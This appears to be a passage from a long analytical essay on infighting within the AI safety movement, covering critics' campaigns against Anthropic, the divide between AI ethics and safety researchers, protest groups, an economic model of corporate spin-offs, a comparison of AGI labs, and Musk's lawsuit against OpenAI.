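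Mohammed Hafez, Michael Gabbay and Emily Kalah Gade found nearly the opposite in *Fratricide in Rebel Movements* (2019), a study of 30 rebel groups in the Syrian civil war. Pairs of groups with distant ideologies were more likely to fight than pairs with similar ones, as were pairs of very unequal size. Sharing a foreign sponsor made no detectable difference. The researchers used hundreds of claims about infighting that the rebels had posted on social media to map which groups had fought each other, then compared the map with differences in the groups' size, foreign sponsors and ideology. They scored ideology by how a group described the war, what kind of state it wanted, and whether its ambitions stopped at Syria's borders.

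These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns dislike and the other concerns fighting. A vegan may often complain about vegetarians and still march beside them, while rebels may respect a rival group and still fight it over a road. The Syrian groups also had a common enemy in the government, so even the most distant pairs belonged to the same broad opposition. The two patterns would look different among AI safety groups. If White and Langer's pattern holds, strict safety groups would single out for criticism the organisation that most resembles them but has made more compromises. If the Syrian pattern holds, safety groups would mostly attack people who want AI built as fast as possible, and ally with one another.

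### Who gets to say what is safe

Disputes over AI safety are partly disputes about who is an expert. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied such disputes in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He asked how scientists persuade the public that their work is science and somebody else's is not, and called this activity boundary-work.

One of Gieryn's cases was John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian Britain. When Tyndall competed with the clergy for authority, he stressed that science was practical and tested its claims against facts, but when he competed with engineers, he stressed that it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Both descriptions were fair, but he used whichever one excluded his current rival. Gieryn found that scientists do this to expand into another profession's territory, expel rivals as impostors,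 and protect themselves from outside control.

AI safety is well suited to boundary-work because it has no licensing body and no agreed test. Anthropic's leaders face critics on two sides, as Tyndall did. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei called building AI too fast "reckless" but warned that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He called Anthropic's course "a middle way". Gieryn's theory predicts that people on either side will try to draw the boundary to exclude Anthropic, though it does not imply that Anthropic's position is insincere.

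### AI ethics and AI safety

The oldest of these divisions separates AI ethics from AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study harm from systems already in use, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and ask who should be held responsible. Safety researchers mostly study how to control AI more capable than today's, including the risk that it kills everyone.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the main complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers have about each other. Ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers, and engineers generally, reply that a call for "justice" is hard to turn into a change in a model's design.

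Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, applies the first complaint to Anthropic. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she faults the company for having concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, at the expense of ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the stronger claim that companies talk about extinction to distract people. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. This is a good answer to the charge of conspiracy, but it does not address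 Khlaaf's complaint, since a sincere worry about the future can still crowd out work on the present.

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI ethics and AI safety researchers by looking at who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on ethics or safety. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. With two camps of about equal size, the figure would be near 50% if researchers ignored camp when choosing coauthors. More than 85% of the connections between the camps came from 5% of the papers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

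The 83.1% figure depends partly on how the study assigned these authors to a camp. By the study's own labels, 51% of them had published work that touched on both subjects, and any collaboration across the divide must include at least one such person. Researchers also tend to write with colleagues from their own department who use the same methods, so a statistician and a lawyer may never work together even if neither dislikes the other.

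A second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), examined how the two fields write about each other in 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, then sorted the papers into four groups by these scores.

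| Way of engaging | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | The paper does not engage with the other field's arguments | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | It acknowledges the other field but keeps to a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | It states disagreements and looks for shared problems | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | It tries to discredit the other side | 32 |

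Fewer than 1% of the papers were confrontational. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were more common in safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to deal with the other side, but a paper received the lowest score if it simply never mentioned the other side, and a technical paper on bias in medical images has little reason to discuss superintelligence. Journals and conferences also discourage insults. Much of the open fighting between the fields happens in the press and on social media, which neither study covered.

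Ordinary differences in training explain some of the distance between the two fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects. The participants agreed that it was valuable, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less and collaborated less with other disciplines. Most of the sample came from the contact list of a conference meant to bring the fields together, so researchers with no interest in the other field are probably under-represented.

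Neither prediction fits this case well. The two fields have enough in common for Simmel's theory to apply, and their values differ enough for the Syrian pattern to apply, but they mostly ignore each other in print. Two groups may need to compete for something specific, such as a grant or a seat on a government panel, before their similarities or differences lead to a fight.

### Working inside a lab or refusing to

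People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether to help build it. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research did much to make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He told them that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model.

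Bengio said he had made the same mistake, playing down his colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his work and could not face the idea that it might do harm. He rejected lab employees' arguments that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that their own company is the only one that would use it morally. In his view, no company or country is ready to build such AI safely.

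Bengio's letter is milder than its headline. He wrote that he was not judging those who stay, and conceded that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he also told readers that if they truly prioritised safety, it was time to go, which makes resignation a test of sincerity. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one of the pressures that changed OpenAI and Anthropic. But Bengio is still appealing to researchers who distrust the existing labs, as the founders of those companies once did.

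The case for staying rests on Hirschman's point that the first people to leave may be those who would have argued hardest. Outside evaluators also need someone inside the company to explain the records and press for access. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn did this as part of his job, and his dismissal shows how easily a company can remove such a person. People who stay can also become resigned to the race. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that it will happen and simply try to make their own part of it as safe as they can.

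Nobody has measured whether leaving a lab or staying reduces the danger more, and the answer probably depends on who would replace the employee. If the lab can replace a careful researcher with an equally careful one, the choice makes little difference. Staying matters more if the replacement would be less careful, but the employee is also the person with the greatest interest in believing that. The financial interest is large at Anthropic, where NPR puts the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion.

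Coser's distinction helps explain why this argument is so personal. People who have refused lab jobs see a safety researcher at Anthropic as a heretic, because the researcher claims the same values but draws the opposite conclusion. That challenges their decision in a way that an engineer who has never worried about AI does not.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The argument became a public campaign on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that led the effort, announced a joint statement against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the centre's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

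*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says the statement singles out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

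The list of names is remarkable. It includes:

- safety researchers, such as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups to warn about superintelligence;
- three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI;
- people from the ethics side, such as Rumman Chowdhury and Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the philosophy behind much safety research;
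- Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name "Beff Jezos" and wants AI built as fast as possible.

*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

The best-supported charge is that Anthropic weakened its pledges. The centre says that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which matches Goldman's reporting at the time. The signatories' claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, because the change was in the news within weeks. On lobbying, the centre says Anthropic tried to weaken AI safety bills, while Axios found that it had pushed harder for regulation than any other lab. Both could be true if the company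 wants regulation but also wants to write the rules. Whether Anthropic is racing is partly a matter of interpretation. It plainly competes at the frontier, and its leaders say it must do so to influence how others behave.

Anthropic defended its record in general terms that autumn. After Coxon's resignation in September, it told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision.

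Amodei went further at the stock exchange on 19 November, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure. This promise is hard to reconcile with the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause. Investors and critics would have to rely on Anthropic's board to enforce it. A special trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but NPR reports that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them.

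The rival explanation applies to some signatories. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models, on which Amodei wants tighter controls. The Authors Guild, whose chief executive also signed, has fought AI companies over copyright. Hendrycks himself advised xAI when it launched in 2023. None of this explains why a Fields medallist or an Oxford philosopher would sign, but members of such a broad coalition can have many different motives, and signing takes very little effort.

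### Campaigners and forecasters

Smaller safety groups have also divided over tactics and purpose. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international pause on training the most powerful models, through lobbying and lawful protest. Activists who had taken part in PauseAI helped start Stop AI in 2024. They wanted a permanent ban on AGI and were prepared to break the law to get it. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

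A protest group, like a breakaway congregation, needs almost no capital, so people who disagree about tactics can start another one. Stop AI has aimed its blockades at a lab, so it does not seem to have treated PauseAI as its main enemy, even though the horizontal-hostility studies might suggest it would.

Stop AI has also had to enforce limits on its own members. In November 2025 it announced that it had expelled one of its founders and warned the police. It accused the founder of assaulting another member and renouncing non-violence. Groups that break the law on principle have a particular need to show which acts they reject. An attack on a lab's employees by anyone connected with the movement would also damage PauseAI and academic safety researchers, even if they had never approved of Stop AI.

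In April 2025, researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize. The company's stated goal is to fully automate the economy, and it builds simulated workplaces where AI models can learn to do jobs. The founders argued that automation on this scale would make people enormously richer. Many safety researchers had seen Epoch as an ally that helped the public prepare for AI, and some complained that its work had instead helped those who wanted to speed AI up.

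Mechanize is a spin-off rather than a splinter organisation, because its founders did not claim to be continuing Epoch's mission. In Coser's terms they were renegades, at least to people who had assumed they shared the safety movement's aims, though they may never have shared them. Epoch's job was to measure trends, and people can study the same rise in capabilities for years and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is good. The founders also had investors ready to fund them, as most founders of AI companies do.

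### What decides who fights whom

These cases give more support to White and Langer than to the Syrian study, but only on the question of whom safety groups attack. The organisers of the November statement chose Anthropic, the lab with the strongest ties to their own movement, and said they did so because it claims to be safe. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, which long counted the company among its closest allies. As expected, people with strict views attacked a similar but more mainstream organisation.

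The alliance behind the statement is a serious problem for the theory that ideological distance drives conflict among people concerned with AI. If that theory were right, safety researchers would be least likely to recruit accelerationists, and Torres and Soares would be unlikely partners. Coser argues instead that conflict creates coalitions. People who share only an opponent can cooperate against it as long as they need to agree on little else. The signatories' statement is three sentences long and proposes no law. A bill to restrict open models would probably put Wolf and Hendrycks on opposite sides.

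The Syrian researchers also found that groups of very unequal size were more likely to fight, which fits this case better. Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, is vastly larger than every organisation that campaigned against it. The statement itself expresses a fear of concentrated power, which an accelerationist, a law professor and a safety researcher can all share. That fear may have done more than doctrine to bring them together.

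Safety groups may also criticise Anthropic simply because they think it is dangerous, regardless of how close it is to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anyone who believes that should criticise Anthropic first, whatever its origins. Bengio's letter also supports this explanation. Bengio, who has as strong a claim as anyone to speak for the safety movement, addressed employees of all the leading labs and criticised Altman, Amodei and Hassabis together. A better test would compare how harshly safety groups treat two labs that are equally powerful but make different claims about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly fit this description, although OpenAI also describes itself as careful.

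### When criticism is accountability

The theory of horizontal hostility may explain why Anthropic's former allies are angry, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. If Anthropic did abandon a promise it had used to recruit staff, its former allies are the people best placed to notice, because they know what it promised and may have turned down other work because of it. Dismissing their complaint as horizontal hostility would let the company avoid answering it.

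Detailed criticism of this kind has changed behaviour before. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, accuses Anthropic of putting hidden non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and retreating only after the public condemned OpenAI for a similar practice. It also questions the independence of Anthropic's board and trust. Readers can check such claims against contracts and company filings, and the company can correct the fault.

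The sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" places the company outside a category that nobody has defined. By the signatories' reasoning no frontier lab would qualify, and they do not say what Anthropic would have to do to regain the label. The more than 100 people who protested outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale, including Coxon, were more specific. They demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, which a company could adopt and an outsider could verify. Adler co-founded an organisation that writes safety benchmarks for AI companies. He too disputes Anthropic's standing, and told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", but a published benchmark at least applies the same standard to every lab.

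Boundary policing and accountability often occur in the same document, as they do in the November statement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that confrontation between ethics and safety researchers can reveal whose evidence people take seriously and why, or can turn into personal attacks and caricature.

### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Whatever its motive, a public attack may change how outsiders see the rest of a movement. Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and have found that it sometimes helps and sometimes hurts the moderates.

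In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that white donors, foundations and the government gave much more to moderate civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970, as some Black activists became more militant. He concluded that militancy had made the moderates more attractive to fund. His study could not rule out a common cause of both trends, such as growing public attention to racism.

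In experiments reported in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described fictional animal-rights and climate groups to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used extreme tactics, because the moderates then seemed less radical by comparison. An extreme agenda without extreme tactics did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar in Britain when they surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked a motorway. Those who became more aware of the activists also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

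Violence is riskier. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined mass non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, some of which had an armed movement alongside them. They found that the armed movements had no consistent effect on whether the non-violent campaigns succeeded, but tended to reduce participation. Large numbers are one of a peaceful campaign's main strengths.

If these results carry over to AI, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look reasonable, provided the blockades stay non-violent. PauseAI's demand for a global halt would not by itself make Anthropic look reasonable, because PauseAI pursues an extreme agenda by ordinary means. The November statement fits the research least well. In the civil rights and climate cases, radicals and moderates put pressure on the same opponent, and the moderates gained from the contrast. Here the critics attacked the moderate organisation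 itself, alongside people who oppose the regulation that both the critics and the organisation say they want. A legislator who already doubts the case for regulating AI could take the statement as proof that even safety researchers distrust the company arguing for it.

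## Testing belief against power, money and ordinary staff departures

Long before anyone tried to build AGI, engineers were leaving their employers to found competitors in industries where nobody thought humanity's survival was at stake. If the departures that produced Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence resemble those earlier ones, the splitting of AGI labs may need no special explanation. Economists who study spin-offs have a model of why people leave. It is a stronger alternative to the sociological account than big egos and easy money, because it also explains why the people who leave are so often convinced they are right.

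### A model without ideology

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, assume that a firm's managers all want it to be as valuable as possible and disagree only about how to achieve that. The firm has to choose a strategy, x. The best possible strategy is the target, θ, which nobody knows. The firm's value is

v = A − (x − θ)²,

where A is what it would be worth with a perfect choice. The further the strategy is from the target, the more value the firm loses.

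Each manager receives evidence about the target over time and forms an estimate of it. The firm's strategy is a weighted average of these estimates, and a manager's weight is his or her influence over decisions. A manager's disagreement, Δ, is the difference between that manager's own estimate and the firm's strategy. In that manager's eyes, the firm is giving up Δ² in expected value. Starting a new firm costs k, so the manager leaves as soon as

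Δ² ≥ k.

Different evidence alone cannot keep people disagreeing. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) notes that "disagreements are not possible among rational actors that talk to each other". If colleagues report their views honestly and know how reliable everyone's evidence is, they will all arrive at the same estimate. The 2009 model therefore assumes that one manager's evidence is more accurate than the others realise. She knows this, so she continues to give it more weight than they do.

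Suppose two managers, a man and a woman, must decide how much to spend on a new project, on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither starts with a firm opinion. His evidence points to 0 and hers to 10. He thinks the two sets of evidence are equally reliable, so he settles on 5. Her evidence actually has a quarter of the variance he assumes, so she gives it four times the weight of his and settles on (4 × 10 + 0) / 5 = 8. They still disagree after telling each other everything. If he recognised how good her evidence was, he would settle on 8 too.

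The table shows what she does in three situations, with values in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Firm's strategy | Her disagreement (Δ) | Loss as she sees it (Δ²) | Cost of a new firm (k) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They share control equally | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5 | She stays |
| He takes full control | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 | She leaves |
| They share control, but investors make founding a firm cheaper | 6.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | She leaves |

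Nobody in this example is greedy, dishonest or devoted to a cause, and the woman who leaves has the same opinion of the project in all three situations. Yet she leaves after losing power or after money becomes available, which is when the rival explanation predicts splits.

### Cars, chips and lasers

Klepper and Thompson built the model to fit what researchers had found about spin-offs. In many innovative industries, former employees of existing firms start at least a fifth of new firms. Successful firms produce more spin-offs than weak ones, and the spin-offs do better than most other newcomers. In several industries, the spin-off rate rises until the parent firm is about 14 years old and then falls. It also rises around the time the parent is acquired and, in some industries, when an outsider becomes chief executive.

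The semiconductor industry is the closest parallel to AGI labs. In 1957 eight leading employees left the company run by William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. They disagreed with him about silicon transistors and had fallen out with him over how he managed them. A defence contractor, Fairchild Camera and Instrument, funded the new firm and later exercised its option to buy it.

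Fairchild's own staff then began to leave. Two groups went in 1961 because the head of research, Gordon Moore, had not seen the full potential of the integrated circuit. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National Semiconductor in 1967, frustrated by a lack of recognition and meagre stock options. A year later Moore left with Robert Noyce to found Intel. Fairchild produced 24 spin-offs in all, and Klepper (2007) writes that its descendants became known as the "Fairchildren".

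Klepper and Thompson list 13 leading semiconductor spin-offs in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986. Twelve followed a dispute over strategy or a conflict with management, and the other, Zilog, followed "personal tensions" at Intel.

The early car industry had similar quarrels. Ransom Olds gave up control of his company to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman with little manufacturing experience, to finance his move into cars. They clashed over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, and Olds had to leave in 1904. He founded a competitor, Reo. Two years later his old company's sales manager and chief engineer also left, after the Smith family withdrew support for a car the two men had proposed. OpenAI's founders refused a similar bargain, turning down Musk's money because he wanted control.

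The laser company Spectra-Physics studied how to shrink one of its products and decided not to. A manager who had worked on the project thought it had more promise, so he helped found Uniphase, which succeeded with lasers for hand-held scanners. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) used data on every firm that entered the laser industry up to 1994 and found that spin-offs inherit knowledge from their parent firms.

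The case histories are weaker evidence than the statistics. They cover prominent spin-offs and rely partly on the founders' own testimony. Founders of chip companies had as much reason as Amodei to remember disagreements about strategy more clearly than disagreements about stock options. Klepper and Thompson also did not count the managers who disagreed just as strongly but stayed. They accept that spin-offs have more than one motive.

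Still, OpenAI resembles these companies more than the churches. A church that had just split was less likely to split again for some years, whereas a successful firm may keep producing spin-offs. OpenAI was about five years old when Amodei's group left and about nine when Sutskever and Murati did, ages at which the spin-off rate in other industries is still rising. It had also changed leaders and taken on a powerful investor shortly before the first of these departures. One chip maker produced 24 competitors without any ideological dispute, so the number of labs descended from OpenAI is poor evidence that ideology caused the splits.

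### Where the model fits AGI labs badly

Managers in the model want the same thing, and better evidence could in principle settle their argument, but the quarrel at OpenAI was partly about what the organisation was for. Everyone in the model also reports their beliefs honestly, while one of Amodei's main complaints was that Altman did not.

The model also leaves out the competition that a spin-off creates, which is a reasonable simplification for lasers. Klepper and Thompson suggest that spin-offs benefit society by rescuing good ideas that employers reject, and that governments might therefore restrict agreements that stop employees from joining or founding competitors. But founders who fear an AGI race should count another competitor as a harm.

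The engineers who left Olds wanted to build a different car, and those who left Fairchild in 1961 wanted to concentrate on a different kind of circuit. Anthropic and xAI, however, built large language models much like OpenAI's rather than starting with a product it had rejected. Like Amodei, OpenAI was betting on scale by the time he left, so a technical disagreement cannot explain his departure. The remaining possible reasons are purpose, trust, control and reward, and quarrels over control and reward are common in the history of ordinary spin-offs.

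People who think AGI will decide humanity's future will see more at stake in any disagreement about how to build it, so belief can be added to the model as a larger loss from disagreement. In the numerical example, if the manager considers the loss three times as important, it rises from 2.25 to 6.75, which is more than the 5 it costs to start a firm. She now leaves, even though she still shares control and the cost of starting a firm hasn't changed. Shared belief can also reduce that cost, because some recruits will accept lower pay and some investors will support the cause. In that case, a departure may need both belief and money.

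### Ten departures compared

The table below covers ten organisations that set out to build general-purpose AI and had at least one founder who came from another leading AI developer. These rules decide what goes in it:

- **Declared ideology** is strong if the founders gave the safety or control of very powerful AI as a main reason for the lab to exist, and weak otherwise.
- **Stated reason** comes from what the founders said publicly around the launch, or from someone close to them if they said little.
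- **Other evidence** includes only private documents, testimony and journalists' reporting on what happened inside the earlier employer or the new lab.
- **Early capital** is money pledged or raised in roughly the first two years.

| Lab and declared ideology | Stated reason | Other evidence of the reason | Early capital | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 (strong) | AI that benefits humanity, without pressure for profit | Emails about fear of Google and DeepMind | $1 billion pledged, much less paid | Became a for-profit company in 2025 |
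| Anthropic, 2021 (strong) | Safer and more reliable AI | Email about an arms race; disputes over trust, rank and credit | $124 million | Discussed a merger with OpenAI in 2023; sold shares to the public in 2026 |
| xAI, 2023 (strong) | A better-intentioned rival to Google and OpenAI | Emails about fear of Google; a failed attempt to control OpenAI | Musk's fortune and $6 billion from a 2024 round | Became part of Musk's SpaceX |
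| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 (strong) | One product, free of commercial pressure | Memos about Altman's honesty; a lost boardroom fight | $1 billion within months | Turned away buyers; one co-founder left for Meta |
| Character.AI, 2021 (weak) | Conversational AI for everyone | Google's reluctance to release the founders' chatbot | $150 million round in 2023 | Shazeer returned to Google in 2024, then joined OpenAI |
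| Inflection, 2022 (weak) | A personal AI for everyone | None public | $1.3 billion round in 2023 | Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff in 2024 |
| Adept, 2022 (weak) | AI that can use any software | None public | $350 million round in 2023 | Amazon hired its chief executive and part of the team in 2024 |
| Mistral, 2023 (weak) | Open models and a European alternative | None public | €105 million within weeks | Still independent after a large funding round in 2025 |
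| Thinking Machines, 2025 (weak) | AI that people can understand and customise | Murati's earlier concerns about Altman; money as a reason for later exits | $2 billion | Three of the founding group returned to OpenAI in 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 (weak) | The wonder of solving hard problems | None public | Seeking investors when Silver left Google | Too new to judge |

Several entries are open to dispute. Suleyman, who co-founded Inflection after DeepMind, has publicly warned about the dangers of AI, so Inflection could count as strong. Mistral's founders treated openness as a principle, which is a belief about who should have AI even if it has little to do with catastrophe. Murati raised concerns about Altman before the board dismissed him in 2023, but she stayed for about ten months after he came back and did not publicly cite distrust as a reason for starting her new lab. OpenAI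 is only partly a departure, because Sutskever left Google to join it but Altman and Musk did not come from an AI lab.

The evidence in the third column is also uneven. Lawsuits and journalists have exposed years of private correspondence from OpenAI, but not from the former employers of Mistral's or Adept's founders. Those founders may have distrusted Google or Meta without leaving public evidence of it.

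Investors gave hundreds of millions of dollars or more in early funding to both groups of labs, those whose founders warned of catastrophe and those whose founders wanted to build a pleasant chatbot. Almost all of these labs seem to have needed money to start, so the fact that a founder raised it is weak evidence of why that founder left.

Large technology companies hired away the leaders of Character.AI, Inflection and Adept within about three years of each company's founding, often along with much of the staff. None of the four strongly ideological labs went to an outside buyer in this way. xAI became part of SpaceX, but Musk controlled both. Founders who mainly want to develop an idea may be happy to do so inside Google if Google pays for it, but founders who think Google should not control AGI have a reason to refuse.

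This is a weak pattern in a small, hand-picked sample. If larger companies had absorbed three of the ten labs at random, all three would have been weakly ideological one time in six. Counting Inflection as strongly ideological would remove most of the pattern. The strongly ideological labs may also have stayed independent because they could raise more money. Safe Superintelligence is the most useful case because it had no revenue. After reports in 2025 that Meta had tried to buy it, Sutskever said the lab was flattered by such interest but would see its work through. His co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer despite their shared mission.

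### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it money, started a competitor and then sued OpenAI. His case is therefore an unusually direct test of whether principle or rivalry drove him, though no court has settled that question. He first sued in February 2024 and moved the case to federal court that August. Semafor reported that he said Altman "stole a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business, and that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" that he brought only after ChatGPT succeeded. On its website, OpenAI also accuses him of "a desire to derail a competing AI company".

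The trial ended on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had argued any harm took place before 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for helping OpenAI.

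Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Such a verdict concerns "timing, not purpose", according to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the deadline to sue passed was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding. A successful appeal would probably reopen the dispute over OpenAI's promises without resolving it.

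A second lawsuit, which is easy to confuse with this case, did not involve a founding promise. xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal its trade secrets, a dispute that could arise between companies in any industry. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI had induced the theft. xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

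The timing of Musk's main lawsuit supports OpenAI's reply. He knew in 2017 that its leaders wanted a for-profit company, and proposed one that he would control. He sued only after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had founded xAI. A reporter explained on PBS that the judge held a trial partly because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew and when. Musk said he had been too busy to follow closely and had read only the first page of some documents. That may well be true, but a donor who regarded OpenAI's non-profit status as sacred would have had good reason to read the rest.

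The remedies Musk sought are harder to interpret. According to DW, he wanted OpenAI to become a non-profit again, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and about $150 billion in damages to go to an OpenAI non-profit. A principled donor could have asked for the same remedies, but they would also have severely weakened one of xAI's main competitors. Musk did not ask for the damages to go to the charity until April 2026, weeks before the trial. In February 2025, he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI's board preserved the charity's mission, and the board rejected the offer.

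Some of Musk's earlier conduct supports him. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he contributed $38 million in OpenAI's first years. He says he kept contributing until 2020, two years after he lost the contest for control, so a wish to own OpenAI cannot easily explain the later payments. However, those payments were small for someone so rich, and he had no competing AI lab at the time.

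Musk's motives also do not determine whether his complaint was right. Twelve former OpenAI employees told the court in 2025 that the company had abandoned its non-profit roots, and Musk's rivalry with Altman does not explain why they would say so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among several witnesses at the trial who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled people or lied. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk evidently did not invent the distrust of Altman for the lawsuit, but people in ordinary companies also distrust their chief executives.

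On balance, rivalry explains the timing of the lawsuit better than principle does. Musk may also have been sincerely angry about OpenAI's change of direction and waited to sue until he had a competitor to promote.

### What belief adds to the business account

The founders' choices to give up money or power are the best evidence of belief. OpenAI's first researchers turned down much higher pay elsewhere. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, although the pledge costs them little until they carry it out. A business motive could account for some of this, since a reputation for principle attracts staff and shares in a new lab can be worth far more than a salary. A researcher's decision in 2015 to accept less pay at a non-profit that had no shares to offer would be harder to explain that way.

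Ordinary ambition also does not easily explain the labs' unusual governance. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' profits at 100 times their investment and left a non-profit board in charge. The board had no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive, which it did in 2023. Founders who cared only about wealth or control would probably not have designed such a board. But employees and Microsoft reversed the dismissal within days, and OpenAI dropped the profit cap when it restructured in 2025. It seems that the founders tried this structure because of their beliefs and that it did not last because of money and power.

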